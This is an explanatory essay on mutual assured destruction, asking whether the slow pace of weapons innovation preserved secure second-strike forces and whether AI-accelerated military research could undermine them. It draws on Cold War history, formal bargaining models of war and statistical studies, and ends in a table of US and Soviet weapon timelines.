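# Mutual assured destruction and the pace of military innovation

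## Secure retaliation and the claim that slow progress protected it

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear-armed rivals could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, so attacking first would be suicidal. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition during the later decades of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia are in it now. In the eight decades since the first atomic bombs, no nuclear power has tried to disarm another by force.

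Why no government has tried to destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal in a first strike is an open question. One explanation is that new weapons arrived slowly enough for each government to see the danger and protect its ability to retaliate in time. This explanation matters more now because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might greatly speed up weapons research, and a protection that depended on slow progress might then fail. Testing the explanation requires first knowing what governments were protecting and how.

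### First and second strikes

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by persuading it that the action would fail or do it more harm than good. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the attacked country's response. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack.

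On this definition, the size of an arsenal matters less than the part of it that would survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Air & Space Forces Magazine, presenting the essay under the same title, summarized his point as basing deterrence not on what a country has "but on what we would have left." Wohlstetter returned to the subject in the magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, where he called a guaranteed second strike the most critical item on the agenda for the 1960s. He wrote that it was neither automatic, as believers in a stable balance of terror supposed, nor easy, as advocates of a minimum deterrent supposed.

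An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to target the rival's nuclear forces instead of its cities, which strategists call counterforce. A disarming strike, also called a "splendid first strike", destroys or disables so much of those forces that the victim cannot retaliate effectively. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to make a force survivable: armouring it (hardening), hiding it (concealment) and having many weapons (redundancy).

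The usual example of hardening is a missile silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground. Its position is known, but it protects the missile unless a warhead lands close enough to crush the silo. Governments also harden their command posts, and some bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

Weapons that can move can be hidden. Russia and China put missiles on large trucks, which crews can park under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move at night or under cloud. The United States has no such launchers, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Submarines are even harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers have to listen for them, and the ocean is noisy and bends sound in complicated ways. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed alongside Lalwani, said that nuclear-powered submarines have so much trouble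 detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

A large force is harder to destroy because it gives the attacker more targets than it can hit. Bombers depend on numbers because a bomber on a known airfield is neither hardened nor hidden, and survives only if it takes off in time or the attacker misses its base. Having several types of weapon also helps. The United States keeps silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known as the triad, whereas Britain relies on submarines alone.

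Each of these protections has a weakness. Accurate warheads can destroy silos, better sensors can find hidden forces, and an attacker with enough warheads can overwhelm a large force. But an attacker facing a mixed force has to do all of this within minutes or hours, with no rehearsal. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escaped would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

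An attacker could also stop surviving weapons from doing harm by cutting the communications that carry the order to fire or by shooting down the missiles in flight. Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the national command.

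Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter, and the disagreement affects every later judgement about whether one side "could have" disarmed the other. On the classic view of MAD, an attack that destroys nine tenths of a large arsenal has still failed, because the remaining tenth would devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they think it worth threatening the rival's forces even without hope of destroying them all. Winter-Levy regards the threshold as a political question rather than a technical one, since it depends on the stakes and on the leaders involved.

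### Deliberate attack, panic and accident

A government that concludes a disarming strike would succeed might launch one even without an alarm or crisis. If it does so because it expects to be weaker later, the attack is a preventive war.

A nuclear war could also begin without anyone having wanted it. A government that believes the other side is about to strike may attack first. It may also fire when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any warhead has landed. This practice is called launch on warning, and the sensors may be wrong. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling considered a situation in which each side fears an attack and knows that the other might shoot out of fear, which gives it a further reason to shoot first. He examined whether these fears could multiply a small initial chance of war, even between rational players who understood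 their predicament.

Survivable forces reduce both dangers by making a disarming strike unattractive and letting a government wait and check whether it is really under attack. Air Force Magazine, introducing Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first flashing light.

However, measures that make a force harder to destroy can also make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy's examples were driving mobile launchers faster, cutting back on radio signals, and giving junior commanders authority to fire. A country could therefore respond to every new threat in time and still end up with a more accident-prone arsenal.

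Slow progress might explain why no government ever saw a good opportunity for a disarming strike. It might also partly explain why governments did not panic, since they have more reason to panic when their forces are vulnerable. It does not explain why particular false alarms ended without a launch. Writing on AI often conflates these dangers, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes them. It lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks, and then says the relationship between AI and stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

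### The essay's claim

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a short version of the timing argument, attributing the absence of nuclear war to "modern deterrence theory, dumb luck, and most importantly, the speed of progress." The essay appears on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI.

The essay starts from three inventions. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) allowed a country to destroy enemy cities from its own territory. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) allowed one missile to deliver warheads to several targets. Thermonuclear staging, the principle of the hydrogen bomb, removed any practical limit on the size of an explosion. Together they made it possible to destroy a whole country with a single order. According to the essay, deterrence never fully broke down because each invention came slowly enough and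 had a small enough effect by itself.

If the United States had acquired a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had not yet fielded a nuclear submarine, American leaders would have had a strong motive to strike before the Soviet force became more varied. Soviet leaders, seeing this, would have had a motive to attack before the Americans decided whether to strike. The closest real case is the American advantage around 1960, which was less extreme.

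In this example, the American motive is preventive, because the opportunity to strike will soon close. The Soviet motive is closer to the fear that Schelling described. The example is most persuasive in showing that one sudden advance creates both the temptation to strike deliberately and the conditions for panic. Leaders do not act on every temptation, however, so the example does not establish that they would strike.

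Extending this history to AI, the essay predicts that an American government with superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) would use them to automate military research, and might move years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals in weapons technology. Rivals would then no longer have the time to protect themselves that gradual progress had given them. The essay gives low odds to disarming a major power by attacking its weapons alone, and higher odds to combining a first strike with missile defences that intercept whatever the strike missed. It concludes that nuclear weapons will mainly give countries more time, which is of little use to a country with no advanced AI of its own.

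The causes the essay gives for peace also overlap. Slow progress gave governments time, but strategists such as Wohlstetter and Schelling had to persuade them to use it to protect their forces. A government with the same thirty years but worse advice might have built a larger arsenal that was more vulnerable to attack.

### Lead and response time

The thought experiment makes the missile arrive early and also keeps the Soviet Union standing still. If both countries had instead gone through the same inventions three times as fast, Soviet silos and submarines would have arrived early too, and the American opportunity might never have opened.

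The security of a retaliatory force depends on the attacker's lead time relative to the defender's response time, which is the time a threatened state needs to notice a new danger to its forces and field an answer. Suppose a new system for tracking submarines takes ten years to go from its first visible signs to deployment, and the rival needs eight years to notice it and respond. The rival is ready with two years to spare. If both sides work ten times faster, the rival still finishes first, in about ten months against twelve. If only the attacker speeds up, its system is ready after one year and the rival is exposed for the next seven, a period known as a window of vulnerability.

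Winter-Levy similarly framed the problem as a comparison between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. He added that a window can open even at an ordinary pace of progress if bureaucracy or politics slows the threatened government.

Long-lived equipment makes the mismatch worse. A paper on international security from OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made what would be a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed for the first time, and submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that vessel's service. The tenfold rate is an assumption used for illustration, not a forecast, but the example shows why a navy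 that replaces its submarines over decades might struggle.

A country can't begin responding to a rival's advance until it notices it. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, questions the common assumption that great powers will see clearly how far their competitors' AI has come. Some advances would be hard to miss, such as filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile shield. But software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images a government already collects might give no outward sign.

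A country can counter a sophisticated threat to its nuclear force with crude measures. Netting over a road, dummy launchers and faster trucks all add to the searcher's work, and none of them requires the country to match the searcher's AI. A ten-year lead in computing therefore doesn't necessarily give a ten-year lead over a rival's nuclear force. The essay contains a similar concession, expressing doubt that the United States could overcome China, which has its own AI industry.

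### Five claims in one

The timing argument sounds like a single proposition but contains five, and they could be true or false in different combinations:

- (a) New weapons came in small steps.
- (b) Rivals used the time to protect their forces.
- (c) No side could ever have disarmed the other.
- (d) This, and not something else, prevented war.
- (e) A faster pace would reverse the result.

Whether the steps were small depends on how they are measured. The hydrogen bomb was an enormous step in explosive power, but this argument requires each step to have had only a small effect on the other side's ability to retaliate. The relevant dates are when a weapon existed in useful numbers, which can be years after the first test. Archives and deployment records provide that evidence. They also help in judging whether rivals used the time well, by showing when a government learned of a threat, what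 it ordered, and when its response entered service.

The claim that neither side could ever have disarmed the other is the easiest of the five to refute, because a single year in which one side could have done so would disprove it. Lieber and Press, writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, accept the conventional view that there was a stalemate in the latter decades of the Cold War, from about the mid-1960s. That leaves the earlier years in doubt. The relevant evidence includes war plans, intelligence estimates, and calculations of what an attack would have destroyed. These can disagree, since a country may have had an opportunity that its leaders did not know about, or its leaders may have believed in one that did not exist.

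Even if retaliatory forces stayed secure while technology advanced slowly, the slow pace may not be the reason. Submarines may be easier to hide than to find at any pace of research, because seawater absorbs radar waves. Lieber and Press think the hider's advantage depended on the technology of the time and is now shrinking. Both explanations fit much of the same Cold War history, but they lead to very different advice about the future.

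Secure retaliation is one of many proposed explanations for why the superpowers never went to total war. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, call nuclear deterrence central to that outcome. D'Ambruoso's *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (2023) also credits mutual vulnerability, along with the fear of uncontrolled escalation and a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Retaliation alone does not easily explain why the United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear second strike. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint to leaders who expected the public to reject such an attack and who did not want another war or to be seen as aggressors. Crisis records and files on false alarms can show what held people back on particular days, and statistical studies can look for patterns across many disputes, but neither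 can establish what would have happened in the Cold War without secure retaliation.

The last claim does not follow from the other four. Slow progress may have been enough to keep the peace without being necessary for it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the general worry that automated research would speed up military technology and that some of the circumstances behind the present peace would disappear or change. Forecasts of weapons development and calculations of future strikes can test parts of this, and war games give some idea of how leaders might behave in the meantime. The history of arms control is evidence about whether governments could deliberately slow the development of a dangerous weapon. Only a formal model allows researchers to change the speed of a shift in power while holding everything else constant.

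## Formal models and statistical studies of fast shifts in power

Political scientists who model war usually treat it as bargaining that has broken down. In these models, two states want the same thing, such as a territory, and each has some chance of taking it by force. The models leave out nearly all historical detail, but they let researchers vary how quickly one state gains power and see whether the outcome changes.

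### Why states fail to strike a bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began from the fact that both sides suffer losses in a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each expects to come out of a war with 30, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. The same reasoning works for other odds. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two governments from a settlement that would have spared them these losses, and not just that someone expected to gain from fighting.

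Fearon thought two explanations of war held up well. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

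Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem. Both sides know of a bargain they prefer to war, but one of them would have a reason to break it later and no higher authority could stop it. Preventive war is an example. A rising state would promise to go easy on its rival in future if the promise gave it time to grow. Once it has grown, it can get more by pressing its advantage, and the rival can see this coming. In his account, the declining state need not expect a later attack. It fights "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger.

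German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power in this way. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later, so there was little point in offering it. In Fearon's view, this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself.

### How large a shift peace can absorb

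Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a general condition. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either state can instead go to war, which destroys a share d of the stream. The winner keeps the rest permanently, and the loser gets nothing. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient states.

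State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. To keep the peace, state 1 has to give state 2 at least what state 2 could get by fighting now. In the current period it can hand over everything. Its promises about later periods have a ceiling, because a strong state 1 would never accept less than it could get by fighting. State 2 attacks if this period's whole benefit plus the most that state 1 can credibly promise is still too little:

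M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

M₁ and M₂ stand for what each state could secure by fighting at a given time, and B for the value of the entire stream, which is 1/(1 − δ). Since 1 + δB equals B, the inequality rearranges to

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's fighting position improves in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each state could secure by force. War follows when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus.

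The simplest case is a single permanent shift. State 1's chance of winning goes up from p to p + D and stays there. Fighting now is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to state 1 and (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to state 2, and after the shift it is worth (p + D)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to state 1. With patient states, the condition shrinks to

D(1 − d) > d

State 2 gains an extra chance D of owning whatever survives the war if it fights before the shift instead of after it, but the war destroys a share d of everything. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. The shift has to exceed 25 points if war would destroy a fifth, and 67 points if it would destroy two fifths.

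Fearon's model treats the cost of war as a one-time loss. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ measures how patient the states are. As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, so very patient states would go to war over almost any shift, however large c is. A one-time loss may be a tolerable description of a border war, but in Powell's model war destroys a share of the benefits in every later period, which is closer to what a nuclear exchange would do.

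His analysis also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Fearon had shown that the two sides never fight over such things if each small concession only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. The stronger party keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker party keeps agreeing because it prefers that to fighting. Fighting becomes possible when one further concession makes the odds jump. In Powell's version, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before, if the state making the concessions also has the stronger bargaining position. If the state making the demands has the stronger position, a smaller jump may be enough.

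This result concerns land transferred by agreement rather than weapons developed in laboratories, but it is the closest the formal literature comes to the claim that nuclear rivals stayed at peace because their weapons improved in small steps. Rivals can renegotiate at every stage of a gradual change, which they cannot do when the change is sudden.

### A shift that takes k years

Most rises take longer than one period, and the same reasoning extends to them. Let the rising state's chance of winning be p₀ today and p_k after k years. The best offer it can make is to hand over everything for k years and then keep only what it could secure by force. The declining state fights if even this is worth less than war today:

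(1 − d)(δ^k·p_k − p₀) > d

Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything (d = 0.2), a benefit loses a tenth of its value for each year of delay (δ = 0.9), and the rising state's chance of winning climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. Only the length of the climb varies.

| Length of the rise | (1 − d)(δ^k·p_k − p₀) | d | Does the declining state fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.416 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.307 | 0.2 | Yes |
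| 5 years | 0.218 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 6 years | 0.180 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 years | 0.063 | 0.2 | No |

War today is worth the equivalent of 0.64 a year to the declining state. The best credible offer is worth about 0.62 a year if the other state's rise takes five years and about 0.66 if it takes six, so the extra year of concessions is enough to make accepting the offer better than fighting. The rising state could also attack partway through its rise, so the same comparison is needed for the intermediate years, as well as for a decision to fight after the rise has begun. Neither check changes the result for a rise of six or ten years.

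So far this supports the idea that fast shifts in power are dangerous. Every row has the same two countries, prize and eventual balance of power, but only the fast rises end in war.

The cut-off depends heavily on how patient the state is, however. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year instead of 10, an eleven-year rise leads to war but a twelve-year rise does not. At 1 per cent the limit is 57 years. A perfectly patient state would fight at any speed, because only the total size of the shift would matter to it. In this model, a state tolerates a slow decline only because most of the losses are distant enough to be discounted. Nobody has measured a government's discount factor, and it presumably differs between a leader facing an election and one who expects to rule for life.

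Krainin reached the general version of this result in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). Earlier models had concentrated on large, rapid shifts, and he showed that slower ones could also cause war if they persisted. In the table's five-year rise, power moves by only 12 percentage points a year. A government that looked one year ahead would never see a reason to fight, because the left side of the condition would be at most 0.07, but a government that looked five years ahead would attack. A historian who wants to test the timing argument therefore has to ask how far ahead leaders were looking as well as how fast the weapons changed.

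### When war destroys more than half of everything

A chance of winning must lie between 0 and 1, so the left side of the condition can never exceed 1 − d. If d is above one half, 1 − d is smaller than d and the condition fails, however fast power shifts. Even if a state went from certain defeat to certain victory overnight, its rival would still do better to accept the terms than to fight.

If two countries in a state of mutual assured destruction each expect to lose nine tenths of what they value in a war, even a sudden change in the conventional balance or in the number of warheads gives neither a reason for preventive war. A fast advance becomes dangerous mainly when it leads a country to expect few losses from war, most obviously by making a disarming strike seem possible.

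An advance of that kind would not reduce the damage equally for everyone, so it helps to split d into two numbers. Let a be the share that the declining state would lose by winning a war now, and b the share that the rising state would lose by winning a war later. The condition becomes

(1 − p₀)(1 − a) + δ^k·p_k(1 − b) > 1

and it cannot hold unless a and b add up to less than 1. A state that expects to lose only a tenth by striking today might do so, then, unless its rival's later victory would cost the rival nine tenths or more. It follows that a rival about to secure its own retaliatory force is a weak reason for preventive war on these terms, since neither side will be able to win cheaply afterwards. A rival about to acquire a disarming strike of its own is a much stronger one.

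Strategists who disagree about damage limitation are basically disagreeing about the size of d. On the classic view of MAD, d is close to 1 however few weapons survive to retaliate. Leaders who believe in damage limitation will put it lower, so they may be tempted in circumstances where, on the classic view, they would not be. Their decision depends on the loss they expect, which may differ greatly from the loss they would suffer.

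Leaders may also put keeping power ahead of the country's interests. In one version of Powell's model, the faction in power fights because victory would help it stay there, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

Faster innovation could also make war more attractive by making weapons obsolete sooner, which would raise the cost of arming. Most models of war count the losses from fighting but not the expense of deterrence. Powell includes that expense and finds that a state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely to prevent it. Leaving aside any advantage from attacking first, patient states would prefer war if the two countries' combined military spending, as a share of everything they produce, exceeded d, the share that war would destroy. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the indefinite cost of staying ahead might drive the United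 States to war or dictatorship. But if war would destroy nine tenths of everything, the two countries would have to spend more than nine tenths of their output on arms before they preferred war.

### First-strike advantages and the fear of surprise

Preventive war plays out over years. A pre-emptive attack may be a matter of minutes, but Powell showed that the same mechanism can produce it. Suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and that waiting for the other side to attack lowers it by f. A state that decides to keep talking gives its opponent the opportunity to strike first, and this amounts to a large and very rapid shift in power. No peaceful division satisfies both sides if

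2f(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, f has to exceed 0.125. Two evenly matched states would then be at risk of war if whoever moved first had a 63 per cent chance of winning. The limit of one half applies here as well, since the condition would fail once war destroyed more than half of everything, even if the first mover were certain to win.

Fearon compared the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. The prospect of a long future together doesn't help, because a single betrayal would be fatal.

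He doubted, though, that this had ever been enough to start a war. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible settlements, which leaves less room for other mistakes. His objection is a good one against any long-standing advantage but has less force against a new one. If a weapon suddenly gave the first mover a large edge, the two sides would not have already lived with it peacefully for years.

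Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack seems to make matters worse, because each side also has to worry about the other's worry. Schelling (1980) worked through the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960. In his game peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking even when he shouldn't, through madness, a mistake, or a secret preference for war. A player who knows this will hold his fire only if the other's P satisfies

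P < 1 − h

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each player can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack. If it is worth nine tenths as much, the limit falls to 10 per cent.

The expected spiral does not appear. With h at 0.5 and a P of 0.2 on each side, both players hold back and the danger stays at its initial level. If even one player's P rises to 0.8, both attack at once. Both players attack if the basic danger is large enough to make either one shoot in self-defence, and otherwise neither does. Fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the danger. Schelling also modelled the game as a series of alternating moves, with each turn representing one more round of "he thinks that I think", and got the same all-or-nothing result.

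Schelling's model produced the spiral of fear again when he made the players nervous instead of calculating. If a householder and an armed burglar downstairs are each more likely to fire the more frightened they are, each can see the other's fright and become more frightened himself. A group that votes can behave the same way, even if every member is rational, because a growing sense of danger brings in more votes for an attack. So can a rational player who has to rely on an imperfect warning system. Governments with early-warning radars and divided cabinets resemble these cases more than they resemble the two calm players of the original game.

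Schelling gives a more general rule for payoffs that are not symmetrical. A player should wait if the odds that the other will attack are smaller than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Secure retaliatory forces raise the first loss, because a mistaken attack brings ruin, and reduce the second, because striking first would not prevent terrible damage. A sudden advance that exposed those forces would reverse both effects and lower the odds of an enemy attack at which a frightened government would strike first. Schelling also concludes that a state may benefit from being less able to surprise its enemy, and may even gain by paying for a better warning system on the enemy's side.

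Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, further weakened the link between first-strike advantage and panic by studying games that remain completely stable even though both sides would gain from striking first. He identified four general conditions that ensure stability and argued that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which was only one of several interacting factors.

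*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of course notes, uses a simpler measure of instability. It multiplies the two sides' penalties for waiting, where each side's penalty is the extra damage it would suffer by striking second. The product is zero if either side loses nothing by waiting. The notes therefore rate the American nuclear monopoly as stable, because the United States would suffer no nuclear damage whoever struck first. This is a reasonable measure of the danger of panic, but it leaves out preventive war, for which the motive ought to be strongest when a monopoly is about to end.

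### Shifts that states can deter or hide

In Powell's condition, the threatened state can keep the peace only by making concessions. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, pointed out that it can also threaten to inflict heavy losses in a war. They objected to treating war as a single event with a random outcome. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory, so the fighting must somehow have made possible an agreement that was impossible before.

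Their model breaks the war into battles. Both sides lose resources in each one, and there is a fixed chance, p, that one side collapses. If only one side attacks, that risk falls entirely on the side it has surprised. After every battle the two can negotiate, and either can break the resulting agreement with another surprise attack. Let T be the largest number of battles that their combined resources would allow. Peace is impossible when

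p²(T − 1) + (1 − p)^T > 1

If each battle has an even chance of eliminating one side, war is certain when the two sides can still fight five battles, and peace becomes possible once they can fight only four. A surprise attack is as effective as before, but there is less left to seize, and the threat of fighting to the end is enough to deter an attack.

In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, large and fast shifts in power are not sufficient for war. Peace fails when neither side can credibly threaten to impose high enough costs on an attacker, and the threat of a long war is hard to make credible because everyone knows that both sides will want to stop early. Leventoğlu and Slantchev mention nuclear strikes as an extreme way around this difficulty, since they impose enormous costs at once. A second-strike capability therefore makes the threat of punishment independent of anyone's willingness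 to keep fighting for years, and a rival's sudden progress matters far less as long as that threat survives. The model also implies that anyone who blames a war on a shift in power needs to explain why the threatened state did nothing to make the shift smaller.

Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), questioned the standard models' assumption that power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. Most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build weapons. If a rival can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. But if the state can arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact, its rival may attack on suspicion, even when the state has not been arming. Debs and Monteiro used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their illustration.

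Their argument implies that a quick but visible programme may be less dangerous than a slow one that nobody can observe, because a rival can bargain over a visible programme or threaten to stop it. However, fast programmes also tend to be harder to detect, because intelligence services have fewer chances to catch them between the first signs and the finished weapon.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes and wars between unequal powers

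Acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power about as abruptly as anything a country can do. If large shifts were enough to cause preventive attacks, such attacks should be common. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have the bomb. Their statistical tests found that governments were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign-policy interests diverged, and when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. Israel's destruction of the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 met all three conditions.

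Britain and France also went from having no bomb to having one, and no one attacked them. The size of the shift alone is a poor guide to whether a state will be attacked, and other governments' expectations of how the new power will use its weapons seem to matter a good deal. The targets in this sample could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking them carried comparatively little risk. That agrees with the models, but it also means the study can't show how a government would treat a rival that already had an arsenal. The study also leaves out programmes that governments gave up for fear of an attack.

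In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Rauchhaus compared nuclear and non-nuclear pairs of states using yearly data from 1885 to 2000. He found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. This looked like good evidence that mutual deterrence works and that nuclear inequality is dangerous.

Bell and Miller disputed both findings in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). The earlier estimate implied that two nuclear powers were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Such figures result from a known problem with the standard statistical method, in which the estimated effect grows towards infinity when a group contains no wars. Using methods better suited to such data, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the likelihood of war between nuclear pairs and other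 pairs. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because states take an interest in more of the world after they acquire nuclear weapons.

The correction shows only that these data cannot settle whether nuclear weapons prevent war. The results depend heavily on how single cases are classified, such as whether the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 was large enough to count as a war. The studies also measure the inequality between a state that has nuclear weapons and one that does not. The timing argument concerns a quite different inequality, in which both states have nuclear weapons and one has become able to destroy the other's.

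### Arms races in quantity and in quality

Research on arms races bears more directly on the pace of innovation. Huntington's *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958) distinguished races in quantity, in which each side builds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which each side tries to replace them with better ones. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war, because they impose a growing burden on both populations and one side may eventually pull clearly ahead. A new type of weapon tends to bring the rivals back towards equality, because it devalues the leader's stockpile. Britain's launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906, for example, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet, and gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal position.

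If Huntington was right, rapid innovation could promote stability, which is close to the opposite of the timing argument. His reasoning assumes that both sides can build the new weapon at roughly the same time, so it fits a race between two industrial powers with similar shipyards much better than an advance that one side makes alone. He also based it on a small number of historical races, nearly all before the nuclear age.

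In *Arms Races and Escalation: Some New Evidence* (1979), Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found what seemed to be striking statistical evidence that arms races are dangerous. An arms race had preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied most of his cases. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Diehl combined the linked disputes and measured military build-ups differently. By his count, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and most of the wars had followed no such build-up.

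Even the stronger version of the result would leave unclear whether arms races cause wars, since governments that expect a war buy weapons for it. Both studies also rely on military spending, which can rise by the same amount whether a country buys a thousand more tanks or one new kind of submarine. Their results therefore don't show whether a race was quantitative or qualitative, in Huntington's terms, or whether an advance in quality was fast or slow.

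The nuclear record has too few cases to fill the gap. The nine states that have nuclear weapons today form 36 pairs, but most of these, such as Britain and France, have no dispute serious enough to cause a war. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other for decades, but forty observations of the same two governments are not independent tests. The data may not include the most important case, in which one nuclear power suddenly becomes able to disarm another. Checking would require knowing when each weapon entered service and what the other side had ready by then, and none of these data sets records either.

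## The archives: how quickly each weapon arrived and how rivals answered

Historians know when most of the main nuclear weapons entered service in the United States and the Soviet Union. In the table, the lag is the time between comparable American and Soviet milestones, and the time to answer is counted from the rival's first test or deployment until the answer was in use.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Lag | Danger to the rival's forces | Main answers | Time to answer |
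|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Tested 1945 | Tested 1949 | 4 years | One aircraft could wreck a bomber base | Soviet: its own bomb (1949). US: fewer bombers overseas, northern radar line (1957) | Soviet 4 years; US up to 8 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Tested 1952 | Tested 1953 (partial fusion) and 1955 (two-stage) | 9 months to 3 years | A miss of several miles would still disable parked aircraft | US: more bomber bases (29 in 1956, 55 planned for 1962) | About 7 years |
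| Jet bomber | B-47 in service 1951 | Tu-16 in service 1954 | 3 years | Less time between warning and attack | Soviet: jet fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (by 1957). US: a third of bombers on 15-minute alert (1960) | About 6 years each |
| Intercontinental missile | Full-range test 1958, in service 1959 | Tested 1957, in service about 1960 | Soviet test 15 months earlier; deployment roughly level | Warning falls from hours to minutes | US: Polaris (1960), Minuteman silos (1962). Soviet: separate silos (from 1966) | US 3 to 5 years; Soviet about 7 |
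| Missile submarine | First Polaris patrol 1960 | Comparable submarine 1967 | 7 years | Attack from nearby waters, by a launcher that is very hard to find | Soviet: separate silos (from 1966), regular patrols (about 1969) | 6 to 9 years |
| Multiple warheads | Tested 1968, deployed 1970 | Tested 1973, deployed about 1975 | About 5 years | One missile could attack several silos | Harder silos and longer-range submarines (1970s), Soviet truck-mounted missiles (1985) | 5 to 15 years |

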